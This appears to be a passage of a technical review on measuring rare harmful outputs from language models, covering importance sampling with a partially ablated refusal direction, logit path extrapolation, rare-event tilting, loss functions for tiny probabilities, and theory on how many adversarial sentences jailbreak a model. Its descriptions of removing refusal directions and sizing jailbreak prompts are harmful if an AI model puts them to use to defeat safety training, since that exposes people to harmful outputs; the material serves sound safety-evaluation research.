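Estimating a log ratio requires an estimate of the baseline probability p, and a well-trained model produces very few harmful outputs to estimate it from. Suppose a tester samples n responses to one prompt and a judge counts k of them as harmful. The estimate of p is k/n, and when harmful outputs are rare, its relative standard error is about 1/√k. A small relative error in p produces an error of about the same size in log p, measured in nats, so the standard error of log p is also about 1/√k. With four harmful samples, this is about half a nat, and with a hundred, about a tenth. For a given k, the number of harmless samples barely affects the precision.

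Parulekar and Liu (2026) calculated this error in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* for a benchmark whose reference probabilities came from 4.3 billion runs of small language models. An event with a true probability of one in a billion appears about 4.3 times on average in that many runs, which gives a relative error of 48%. At one in ten million, it appears about 429 times, and the error falls to 4.8%.

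The standard error of an estimated log ratio is √(1/k₀ + 1/k₁), where k₀ and k₁ are the numbers of harmful samples before and after the change, so the smaller count contributes most of the error. If equal-sized samples contain 4 harmful responses before an edit and 400 after it, the estimated ratio is 100, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 37 to 270, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the count of 4.

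### The price of detecting a doubling

Researchers often plan an experiment for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of the stated size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. To detect a rise from p₀ to p₁, each version of the prompt then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

samples, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that match the 5% and the 80%. The table applies the formula to a doubling.

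| Baseline p | Samples per version | Harmful samples before | Harmful samples after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 200 | 20 | 39 |
| 0.001 | about 24,000 | 24 | 47 |
| 0.0001 | about 240,000 | 24 | 47 |
| 0.000001 | about 24 million | 24 | 47 |

The number of harmful samples needed hardly changes from row to row, but a tester must generate more responses to find them as the baseline falls. At a baseline of 0.000001, the tester needs about 47 million responses from the two versions together, 15 times as many as Angell and colleagues drew from each model for all 313 of their requests.

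Larger rises are easier to detect, but their size can still be impossible to measure. Suppose an edit raises p from 0.000001 to 0.0001, and a tester draws 80,000 responses to each version. The edited prompt produces about eight harmful responses, while the original produces none in 92% of tests. When the original produces none, the tester can safely conclude that p rose. But 80,000 harmless responses are compatible with any baseline up to about 0.00004, so the tester cannot distinguish a threefold rise from a hundredfold one.

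With no harmful samples, the estimate of p is zero and its logarithm is undefined. Several common fixes give very different results. Suppose a prompt produces 0 harmful responses in 10,000 before an edit and 5 in 10,000 after it. Adding half a response to each count gives a ratio of 11, adding one gives 6, and replacing the zero estimate with a floor of 0.000001 gives 500.

Dropping such prompts causes a different error. If p is 0.00001, only about one test in ten will include any harmful response among its 10,000 samples. In those tests, the estimated baseline is 0.0001 or more, at least ten times too high, so the ratios that stay in the analysis are too low.

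The absolute change doesn't have this problem. In the same example, it is 0.0005, give or take 0.0002. This practical advantage is largest for rare outputs, the same ones that make the relative measure attractive.

### Sampling from a model that refuses less

Precision depends on the number of harmful samples, so finding more of them per response generated would improve it. Angell and colleagues did this with importance sampling, sampling responses from an altered copy of the model called the proposal model.

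To build the proposal model, they looked for a direction in the model's activations associated with refusal. At each layer and each token position between the end of the request and the start of the reply, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful requests and, separately, over 128 harmless instructions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gave a candidate direction. Using 64 further prompts, they picked a candidate whose removal made the model comply with harmful requests while barely affecting its answers to harmless ones, and whose addition made the model refuse harmless ones.

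They then removed this direction only in part. If h is the activation vector and r the refusal direction, the altered activation is

h − λ · (r · h) · r,

with λ between 0 (no change) and 1 (complete removal). A larger λ produces more harmful answers, but they resemble the original model's own harmful answers less, and the later correction for the alteration becomes noisier.

Two further adjustments keep the proposal model close to the original. Mixing blends the steered and original models' probabilities at each token, in a fixed proportion. Switching uses the steered model for only the opening tokens and the original model for the rest. Switching suits this problem because a response that starts by complying will often keep complying without further steering.

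Mixing also ensures that the proposal model can produce every response that the original can, which the method requires. This guarantee is weak on its own, because if the original model has half the weight at each token, a 100-token response could be 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the proposal model than under the original. If the proposal model switches to the original after ten tokens, the factor is at most 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

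An ideal proposal model would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the original model does. A single sample from it would be enough to calculate p exactly. Nobody can sample from it directly, so Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to search a grid of settings for the closest match. They generated responses with randomly chosen settings, kept the harmful ones, and weighted them to represent the original model's harmful output. They then chose the settings that gave these responses the highest weighted average log probability. They ran this search on a tenth of the requests and used the resulting settings for all of them.

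The last step is the correction. For n responses drawn from the proposal model, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/n) · Σ [P(x | c) / Q(x | c)] · h(x, c),

where P is the original model's probability for the response, Q is the proposal model's, and h(x, c) is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. Take the earlier example of a prompt with only two harmful responses, and call them A (probability 0.000008) and B (0.000002). The proposal model produces A 40% of the time and B 5% of the time. Each A then has a weight of 0.00002 and each B a weight of 0.00004. A thousand samples contain about 400 of A and 50 of B, with a total weight of 0.01, and dividing by a thousand gives 0.00001, the correct value of p. The typical error is about 4%. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 responses to find one harmful answer on average.

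### How well the estimates held up

Angell and colleagues compared 1,000 importance samples per request with 10,000 plain samples, using the same five open models and 313 requests as in their repeated-sampling test. Most of the estimates agreed. They report matching the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 importance samples. With 500 plain samples, a tester would see no harmful response to such a request 95% of the time.

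They also tested the method on harmless but leading questions, 20 that invite flattery and 20 that invite invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault. This fits the theory, since the number of harmful samples from a good proposal model need not fall as p falls. The reduction in samples needed when p is 0.000001 could therefore be much larger than twentyfold. If it were only twentyfold, detecting a doubling of p would still take more than a million samples per version.

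Nobody has checked the estimates at probabilities that low. The comparison left out every request with no harmful response among the 10,000 plain samples, so it provides little evidence about values of p well below 0.0001. It also replaced any estimate below 0.000001 with that value. The brute-force estimates are rough even within the range it covered. An estimate of 0.001 is based on ten harmful responses, and its 95% interval runs from 0.00048 to about 0.0018. (Angell and colleagues' footnote gives the upper end as 0.00018, which must be an error because it is below the lower end.) For a single harmful response in 10,000, the interval runs from about 0.0000025 to 0.00056.

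Elsewhere they report much smaller baselines without the floor. For one request about making someone feel inferior, the estimate is 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and 0.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. A ratio to the Qwen baseline would be infinite. The Phi-4 figure is hard to take literally, because p includes the judge's mistakes. For p to be that low, the judge would have to misread fewer than one in 200 billion of Phi-4's refusals. More likely, the proposal model refused so seldom that its samples included no misread refusals. The figure may still be a fair estimate of how often Phi-4 gives real help, but that differs from the quantity plain sampling measures, which includes misread refusals.

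The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial systems. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason before answering, though they give formulas for extending the method to reasoning models and longer conversations.

### When the baseline is too low

Importance sampling is unbiased, so its average over many repeated runs is correct, but a single run can be badly wrong if the proposal model rarely produces some of the original model's harmful answers. In the example with responses A and B, suppose the proposal model now produces A only once in 10,000 samples. In nine runs out of ten, a thousand samples contain no A, and the estimate of p is 0.000002, a fifth of the true value. In the remaining run, A usually appears once with a weight of 0.08, and the estimate jumps to 0.000082, about eight times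 too high. A tester who runs the method once will therefore probably get a baseline that is much too low, with no sign of the error in the data.

This could easily happen with real models. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful reply about fake passports opened with a legal warning and then gave the steps. A model with its refusal direction removed might skip the warning, in which case its samples would contain few replies of the kind the original model gives.

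Suppose an edit raises p to 0.001, which is common enough to estimate well. The true ratio is 100, but the underestimated baseline makes it 500. The absolute rise is about 0.001 with either baseline. If the tester compares 25 edits of the same prompt, all 25 ratios are five times too high, but their order is still correct because they share a denominator. When the tester compares different prompts, the order can be wrong, because the prompt with the most badly underestimated baseline will tend to look more sensitive than the rest even if it isn't.

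A tester can guard against this by repeating the estimate with several proposal models that differ in steering strength or method, and by checking how much of the total weight comes from the few samples with the largest weights. If a single response supplies most of the weight, the estimate is unreliable. Evenly spread weights don't guarantee a reliable estimate, because a run that misses A completely also has them.

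### The slope from the same samples

The log-derivative does not require a second set of samples. By the score-function identity, it is a weighted average over the harmful responses, and importance sampling already supplies both the responses and the weights. For each harmful response x, the tester computes the gradient of log P(x | c) and then takes the weighted average,

When harmful outputs almost never appear, a sample from the model P will probably contain too few of them to estimate the relative change in their probability p. We can instead sample outputs x from a distribution Q that produces harmful outputs more often, and weight each one by w = P(x | c) / Q(x | c), where c is the context, to correct for the change in distribution. The estimate is then ∇ log p ≈ [Σ w · h · ∇ log P(x | c)] / [Σ w · h], where h is 1 if x is harmful and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over the samples from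 Q.

In the earlier example, the steering move changed the log probability of A at a rate of 3 and the log probability of B at a rate of −2. With the good proposal model, the 400 samples of A contribute 0.024 to the numerator and the 50 samples of B contribute −0.004. Dividing their sum, 0.02, by the total weight of 0.01 gives a log-derivative of 2, which is the true value.

Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities, not slopes, so this use of their samples is untested. It should avoid some of the trouble with ratios because it does not subtract one noisy logarithm from another. Its standard error is the spread of the rates divided by the square root of the effective number of harmful samples. In the example the spread is 2, so 25 equally weighted harmful samples would give a standard error of 0.4.

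Missing responses also distort both the baseline and the slope, but in different ways. If the proposal model never produces A, the estimated baseline is five times too low. The slope estimate loses A's weight from both its numerator and its denominator, so it equals the rate for B alone, −2. This is no larger in size than the true slope, but it has the wrong sign, so the tester would conclude that the steering move makes harmful answers rarer.

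A tester could likewise reuse the responses for a finite edit to the prompt by computing their probabilities under the edited wording. Part of the random error would then cancel because both estimates use the same responses. But some harmful answers become likely only after the edit, so the sample would contain few or none of them, and the estimated ratio would usually be too low.

### When no harmful example turns up

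All of these calculations need at least some harmful samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether one can estimate an output's probability without finding a single example of it. In their simplified version of the problem, the model always outputs the most probable next token, so the randomness is in the input, which is a string of random tokens such as hexadecimal characters or English words. They tried to estimate the probability that a random input makes the model output one particular token.

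"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input. For each combination, reference probabilities came from running the model on 4.3 billion random inputs, and there were usually 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times per target, so plain sampling would usually find no examples.

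Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs likely to trigger the target token. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, guided by gradients, and works better on larger models, where combinations of tokens matter more. Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. Their main extrapolation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each activation into a part along one important direction and a remainder. It treats the two parts as independent and recombines them in every possible pair, so 65,000 activations yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target token.

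The importance sampling methods had the lowest losses. On the four-layer model, the random walk had an average loss of 1.48, compared with 2.16 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition and 2.62 for guessing the best constant. A method would have a loss of 1.48 if all its estimates were about 3.8 times too low, or about 11 times too high. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a shorter account of the work, adds that more advanced sampling methods might have done better.

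Wu and Hilton nevertheless argue for developing extrapolation further, because importance sampling will probably return zero whenever triggering inputs are hard to find. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to work out by treating the output as random. Sampling would have a similar problem with a harmful behaviour that only a secret phrase unlocks.

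### Climbing towards the rare outputs

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, returned to the randomness in a model's responses and borrowed a technique from statistical physics. Instead of steering the model, they tilted its distribution. They gave every possible response x a numerical score φ(x) and changed its probability to

P_λ(x) = P(x) · exp(−λφ(x)) / Z(λ),

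where λ sets the strength of the tilt and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to one. With λ = −0.5, a response that scores ten points higher gains a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

Sampling directly from the tilted distribution is impractical because nobody knows Z(λ), so Dorman and colleagues used a chain of small changes. The software cuts the current text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts the new text with a probability that depends on the scores of both texts. The researchers increased the tilt in ten stages in each direction and combined the samples from all stages to recover the original distribution.

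The model was TinyStories-8M, which has 8 million parameters and writes children's stories. The score was a readability index based on word and sentence length, so a high value meant text too difficult for a child. The experiments also covered the log probability of the text itself. Tilted and direct sampling each used roughly 400 million tokens. Direct sampling produced about 4 million stories but no samples in much of the tail, while tilted sampling reached densities several orders of magnitude lower.

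In slides for a July 2026 conference, Dorman and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as about 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples, a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling. The paper reports about 7 million samples, which would make the gain nearer 10⁷. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the tail estimates by nearly 100%, and they consider these estimates likely to be of the right order of magnitude. Estimates this precise are good enough to detect a thousandfold rise in p, but not a doubling.

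According to the slides, the method also does not need the model's weights, so outside testers could use it where they could not use steering. Applying it to harm is harder. Readability varies smoothly, so each small change to a story moves the score a little, whereas a judge that returns 0 for nearly every response gives the chain no indication of which changes lead towards harm. Dorman and colleagues suggest building a smoother score that correlates with the property of interest. They also found that some of the most extreme stories were nonsense, with one syllable repeated dozens of times to form a very long word. A chain guided by a harm score might similarly collect text that the judge wrongly rates as harmful.

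### Scoring errors across many orders of magnitude

Comparing estimation methods requires a measure of error, and squared error is unsuitable for such small probabilities. If the true probability is one in a billion and the estimate is one in a million, the estimate is a thousand times too high, yet the squared error is only about 10⁻¹². Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true value to the estimate. This loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, as many of theirs were, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve that made the zeros positive. Fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in a real application.

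Parulekar and Liu propose a replacement, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability q and an estimate r, its basic version is

L = q^(α − 2) · ∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, with t running from q to r.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when r is zero, and the factor in front makes the loss from a tenfold error about the same whether q is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The exponent α sets the relative penalty for overestimates and underestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both give a loss of about 3. At α = 2, which gives the Itakura–Saito loss when ε is zero, the low estimate gives a loss of 6.7 and the high one 1.4. For any α, a forecaster who is unsure of the true value minimizes the expected loss by reporting the mean of their beliefs about it, a property that statisticians call propriety.

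They applied it to Wu and Hilton's benchmark and added a method of their own, which moves a population of 2,000 activations towards producing the target token in stages. Each stage discards the 60% furthest from producing it, refills the population with copies of the rest, and varies the copies at random. Multiplying the 40% survival rate over about 23 stages gives a probability below one in a billion. The table gives average losses for the four-layer model. Each column has its own scale, so losses are comparable only within a column.

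| Method | Itakura–Saito, after fitting (Wu and Hilton) | α = 1.5 (Parulekar and Liu) | α = 2 (Parulekar and Liu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| Staged activations | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

The importance sampling methods ranked best in Wu and Hilton's evaluation but worst in Parulekar and Liu's. Their frequent estimates of zero did little harm after Wu and Hilton's fit, but greatly worsened their scores when Parulekar and Liu scored the estimates without a fit. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improved its results. The ranking of the other two methods depends on α. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to estimate too high, which is penalized only lightly at α = 2, while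 the staged method is closer to the truth on average but sometimes far too low.

None of these methods is accurate enough to measure a modest relative change. At α = 1.5, a loss of 28 is roughly equivalent to every estimate being wrong by a factor of 250, although a few very large errors probably account for much of the average. The tests also involved single tokens from tiny models, so they show how estimators fail on rare events in general, not how they perform on harmful answers.

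Parulekar and Liu recommend a high α for audits of catastrophic risk because an underestimate could hide a real danger. That is sensible for estimating the probability itself, but overestimating the baseline can make the rise from it look too small, so that the model seems harder to push than it is. An error that multiplied every probability by the same factor would cancel out of the log ratio. Quadratic Logit Decomposition's errors would not cancel, because it overestimates the rarest events the most and would inflate the baseline more than the probability after the change. For measuring relative change, α = 1.5 is the more natural choice, since a baseline ten times too low and one ten times too high both distort the log ratio by 2.3 nats, in opposite directions.

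## From a local slope to a large rise

Even an exact log-derivative describes only a small change, and a jailbreak is a large one. Taking p from 0.000001 to 0.5 multiplies it by half a million, which raises log p by 13.1 nats. Along any smooth path from the original model to a compromised one, the total rise in log p is the log-derivative added up over the path. The starting slope therefore predicts the total only if the slope stays about the same along the way. If it stays at 2 per unit of steering strength, p reaches 0.5 after about 6.6 units. If it drops to 1 almost immediately, the attacker needs about twice as much steering, and if it drops to zero and stays there, p stops rising before it reaches 0.5.

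The slope has to fall eventually, because p cannot exceed 1, but it matters whether this happens while p is still tiny or only once p is large.

### Blending a model with a less guarded copy

In 2026, Francisco Pernice of MIT and Santiago Aranguri of the AI company Goodfire tested a method they call Logit Path Extrapolation, which depends on the slope staying constant. It needs two versions of a model, the safety-trained original and a copy that refuses much less. They used Qwen 3 4B, an open Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, and a copy of it with the refusal direction removed. Angell and colleagues weakened the same kind of direction to build their proposal model.

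Before each token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every candidate, and the software converts the logits into probabilities. Pernice and Aranguri ran both versions on the text so far and blended their logits:

blended logit = s · (original logit) + (1 − s) · (altered logit),

where s is 1 for the original model and 0 for the altered copy. They drew every token of the response from this blend.

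To see why we might expect log p to change regularly along this path, suppose the whole answer depends on one token with two options, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a compliant answer. The log-odds of compliance are then the difference between two logits, so they change linearly with s in the blend. When p is small, log p nearly equals the log-odds, so it is also nearly linear in s. Real answers have many tokens and many options at each, so the relationship is no longer exactly linear, and only an experiment can show how close it is.

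Pernice and Aranguri found that log p was roughly linear in s wherever compliance was below 50%. Their procedure starts close to the original model, at s = 0.95, and moves towards the altered copy in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 responses at each step until at least half of them comply. It then moves back towards the original, drawing 13 to 100 responses per step, and stops when none of them complies. They fit a straight line to the logarithms of these compliance rates and extend it to s = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

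As an invented example, suppose the blend complies 50% of the time at s = 0.4 and 1% of the time at s = 0.7. The rate falls 50-fold over a distance of 0.3, and another 0.3 brings it down 50-fold again, to 0.02% at s = 1. Sampling directly from the original model would take 5,000 responses on average to produce a harmful one.

The error grows as the line is extrapolated further. If the true rate at s = 0.7 is 2% instead of 1%, the correct answer is 0.0008, four times as high. A tester who draws 100 responses at that point will see exactly one harmful response 27% of the time and wrongly conclude that the rate is 1%. Measuring at more points reduces the error. But a tester cannot measure a nonzero rate below 1% with 100 responses, so a baseline of 0.0001 is at least a hundred times lower than any rate used to fit the line.

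Pernice and Aranguri took 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and drew 100,000 reference responses to each from the original model. They kept the requests the model never complied with in 100 responses, and split these into two groups by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. They scored each method by the chance that it gives a higher estimate to a request from the group with some compliance than to one from the other group. Logit Path Extrapolation matched the score of plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses.

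It also beat importance sampling, though the version in the comparison sampled directly from the altered copy, without the partial steering and tuning that Angell and colleagues used. Telling two groups apart is also easier than estimating p. The score would not change if every estimate were ten times too high, so the result is better evidence that the method ranks requests correctly than that its probabilities are accurate.

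Pernice and Aranguri name two limitations. The method needs another model in which the behaviour is common, and the linear relation is an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere. Like importance sampling, the method could also fail if the two versions misbehave in different ways. Suppose both versions give harmful answers with a legal warning one time in ten thousand, while the rate of blunt harmful answers goes from one in ten million in the original to 50% in the copy. Nearly all the harmful answers from the blends will be blunt, so extending the line to the original will give an estimate of about one in ten million, a thousand times too low.

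Importance sampling does not rely on linear extrapolation. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested a version that alters the model's weights, using events as rare as one in a billion.

If the line were straight, the log-derivative measured at one point could be used to predict the probability elsewhere on the line. In the invented example, the slope is 13 nats per unit of s everywhere between the two models. Someone who measured it at the original model, where p is 0.0002, could correctly predict that p reaches 50% after a move of 0.6 towards the copy. Pernice and Aranguri's results make this plausible for one small model and one way of altering it. However, they did not measure the slope at the original model and use it to predict the rise. A reworded prompt also does not lie on a path of this kind.

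### A harmful component that gains weight

A theory of adversarial prompts by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, also leads to a nearly constant slope. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋, with weight α, and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Before any prompt, α may be minute. A prompt then changes the weights in the way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. If a sentence is 100 times as likely under P₋ as under P₊, adding it to the prompt multiplies the odds of the harmful component by 100. On a log scale,

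log-odds of the harmful component = log[α / (1 − α)] + log[P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)].

An attacker therefore wants sentences that are typical of the harmful component and unusual for the other. Wolf and colleagues assume that such sentences are always available. Specifically, when someone samples a prompt from P₋ sentence by sentence, each new sentence adds more than β nats to the log ratio on average, however long the prompt already is. They also assume that every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and that the harmful component's expected score is at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt, even one full of polite refusals.

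Under these assumptions, their main theorem states that for any ε above zero there is a prompt of

(1/β) · [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences after which the whole model's expected score is below γ + ε. The proof is short. The log ratio averages more than βn over prompts of n sampled sentences, so at least one particular prompt must exceed βn. That prompt shrinks the odds of the well-behaved component by a factor of at least e^(βn), and at the stated length too little of it is left to raise the score by ε.

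If α = 0.000001, ε = 0.1 and β = 5, the three logarithms are 13.8, 2.3 and 1.4, which add up to 17.5. Dividing by 5 gives 3.5, so four sentences from the attacker are enough. If the developer makes the harmful component a million times rarer (α = 10⁻¹²), the sum rises to 31.3 and seven sentences are enough, three more than before.

In the simplest case, the harmful component always gives harmful answers and the other never does, so p equals the current weight of the harmful component. If each sentence adds exactly β nats, p follows a logistic curve, and log p rises by almost β per sentence until p is large. The number of sentences needed to reach p = 0.5 is then about log(1/p) divided by β. An attacker would therefore want to know the log-derivative, and the absolute derivative can mislead badly. For example, a prompt with p = 0.000001 and β = 5 has the same absolute derivative, 0.000005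 per sentence, as a prompt with p = 0.0001 and β = 0.05, but the attacker needs about 3 sentences for the first and 184 for the second.

Under the formula, training can also make a harmful answer rarer and easier to obtain at the same time. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times as large in a chat model trained on human feedback as in a pretrained model. They conjecture that this training lowers α but raises β. To use invented numbers, if α falls from 0.01 to 0.000001 while β rises from 1 to 5, the length needed for even odds falls from 4.6 sentences to 2.8.

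Kapoor and colleagues' results with real jailbreaks also suggest that the baseline alone is a poor guide. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a far lower baseline than Mistral-7B-Instruct, but under the most effective of 18 jailbreak templates its harmful-output probability reached 0.907, compared with 0.782 for Mistral.

Attacks are harder in a conversation because each refusal stays in the model's context as evidence for the well-behaved component, and the attacker has to write enough to outweigh it. Generating n responses and releasing only the best-behaved one helps much less in theory, since it increases the guaranteed length by log(n)/β. With 100 responses and β = 5, the increase is less than one sentence.

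### Finding the prompt

The theorem proves that a prompt exists, which is much weaker than showing that someone can find it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible prompts of 80 tokens, or about four sentences. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that in real applications nobody has access to the harmful component, so nobody can sample prompts from it.

They partly answer this with another theorem, which shows that most prompts sampled from P₋ work if they are long enough and the log ratio doesn't vary too much between samples. For one behaviour, they estimated β at 20 and the variance of the log ratio at 50 per sentence. With α and ε as in the example above, a prompt of just over five sampled sentences would then succeed at least 90% of the time.

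They also built a substitute for the harmful component by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B chat, an older Meta model, on text that displays an unwanted behaviour, either agreeableness or opposition to immigration. They estimated β at 5 to 20 and log(1/α) at 18 to 30, which puts α between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. They then sampled prompts from the substitute and gave them to the original chat model. For agreeableness, it took about three sentences to make the model display the behaviour, roughly as the theory predicted.

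This is decent evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show that outsiders can exploit it. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can usually train its refusals away, so they don't need a clever prompt. Someone attacking a closed commercial model would have to sample prompts from another model and hope that they transfer, which the experiment did not test. Prompts sampled from a harmful component will also tend to look harmful, so a filter on incoming messages, which the theory doesn't include, might catch them. Getting a model to start expressing an opinion is also very different from getting it to give working instructions for a weapon.

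Finding an input that elicits a failure also does not show how often the failure occurs, as Yang and colleagues point out.

### How straight the lines are

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured the effects of both prompts and steering on the same behaviour. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about statements that fit a certain persona, such as a psychopath. Before each question they placed up to 128 examples of answers in character, and they added a steering vector of strength m to the activations. The formula they fitted has the form

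log-odds of an answer in character = b + a · m + g · N^κ,

where N is the number of examples, κ is less than one, and a, b and g are constants.

The formula makes steering logistic, so each unit of strength adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever the model starts. Each further example in the prompt adds less than the one before, whereas in the theory of Wolf and colleagues every sentence adds at least β on average. The difference matters for very rare outputs. If κ were 0.5, a model that started twice as far below even odds, measured in log-odds, would need four times as many examples, compared with twice as many if β were constant. An attacker who extrapolated from the slope over the first few examples would therefore underestimate how many more were needed.

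Across five personas, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities, at steering strengths that Bigelow and colleagues had left out of the fitting. However, this correlation depends almost entirely on the larger probabilities. It would hardly change if the formula predicted 0.0001 when the true value was 0.000001, so it is little evidence that the formula is accurate at the low probabilities where safety-trained models usually start. The formula also describes averages over many questions, and it stopped working at large steering strengths. With some models, such as Phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

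Strong steering may help an attacker less than expected, partly because it damages the model. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) derives that steering towards good behaviour improves alignment in proportion to the length of the steering vector, while the probability of answering general questions correctly falls with the square of the length. Steering towards harm probably reduces the model's competence in a similar way, and the model needs competence as well as compliance to give a harmful answer.

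The derivative at zero strength reflects the linear gain but not the quadratic loss. Suppose steering at strength m adds 3m to the log probability that the model does not refuse, and subtracts 0.5m² from the log probability that its help is any good. The slope at zero is 3, so an attacker who extrapolates linearly from a baseline probability of 0.000001 would expect to reach 0.5 at a strength of about 4.4. But the gain peaks at 4.5 nats when m is 3, which is a 90-fold rise, so the probability never exceeds about 0.00009.

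### When rarer outputs look more sensitive

On a logistic curve, the log-derivative is almost the same at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.000001. It behaves very differently in an equally familiar model, where some quantity inside the system varies randomly between responses, following a normal distribution, and a response is harmful whenever the quantity exceeds a threshold. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If the threshold is d standard deviations above the mean, then p = Φ(−d), and an attack that shifts the mean t standard deviations towards the threshold raises p to Φ(t − d).

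The table gives distances in units of t for the logistic curve and in standard deviations for the Gaussian threshold, so they can be compared only within a column.

| Baseline p | Log-derivative, logistic | Log-derivative, Gaussian | Shift to reach 0.5, logistic | Shift to reach 0.5, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.75 | 2.2 | 1.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.67 | 4.6 | 2.33 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 3.96 | 9.2 | 3.72 |
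| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 4.95 | 13.8 | 4.75 |

With the Gaussian threshold, the log-derivative grows as p falls, because the tail of a normal distribution gets steeper in relative terms farther from the mean. The log-derivative is always slightly larger than d. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies a p of 0.01 by about 9 and a p of 0.000001 by about 87.

This is a problem for using the log-derivative to compare prompts. The output with probability 0.000001 has nearly twice the log-derivative of the output with probability 0.01, yet it takes twice the shift to make it likely. Here a high log-derivative indicates that the output is far from likely. The absolute derivative ranks the two correctly, at 0.027 for the more probable output and 0.000005 for the other, but only because it tracks p, and a tester could have ranked them by p alone.

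For a single prompt, the slope also predicts the distance to p = 0.5 less accurately on the Gaussian curve than on the logistic curve. At p = 0.000001, extending the Gaussian slope of 4.95 in a straight line gives a distance of 2.65 standard deviations, but the true distance is 4.75. The same calculation on the logistic curve gives 13.1 units, close to the true 13.8.

The choice of curve affects extrapolation in the other direction even more. In the invented example of a blended model, compliance was 50% at s = 0.4 and 1% at s = 0.7. At s = 1, a straight line in log p gives a rate of 0.0002, a straight line in log-odds gives 0.0001, and a Gaussian threshold gives 0.0000016, more than a hundred times lower than the first estimate. Halfway between the two measurements, at s = 0.55, the three curves give rates of 7%, 9% and 12%. With 100 responses, the standard error there is about 3 percentage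 points, so a tester could easily fail to tell the curves apart.

Pernice and Aranguri observed nearly straight lines, which favour the logistic or log-linear shape for their path, and the steering results of Bigelow and colleagues are logistic too. Other changes may not behave the same way. The shape depends on the tail of the noise. A logistic curve is also a threshold model, but with noise whose tail shrinks at a constant relative rate. If the tail is heavier still, such as a power law, the log-derivative gets smaller as the output becomes rarer.

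Parulekar and Liu note that language model activations have heavy tails and large outliers, and that these can remain after the usual rescaling, which removes correlations between activations but doesn't make them independent. They attribute Quadratic Logit Decomposition's overestimates to this. A Gaussian threshold would therefore be a risky default for noise inside a language model, although it is the natural choice when the noise is Gaussian.

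### Log probability as a distance

When the noise is Gaussian, the probability of an accident reveals how far away the accident is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this idea to explain why tiny changes to a picture can fool an image classifier. Add normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the picture, and let p be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance to the nearest error is

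d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. For a small picture made of 3,072 numbers, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original. A change in exactly the right direction can therefore be more than 20 times smaller than the random changes that fail 1% of the time. Random noise spreads over all 3,072 dimensions, and only the part that points at the boundary counts.

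For small p, the formula is close to

log p ≈ −d² / (2σ²),

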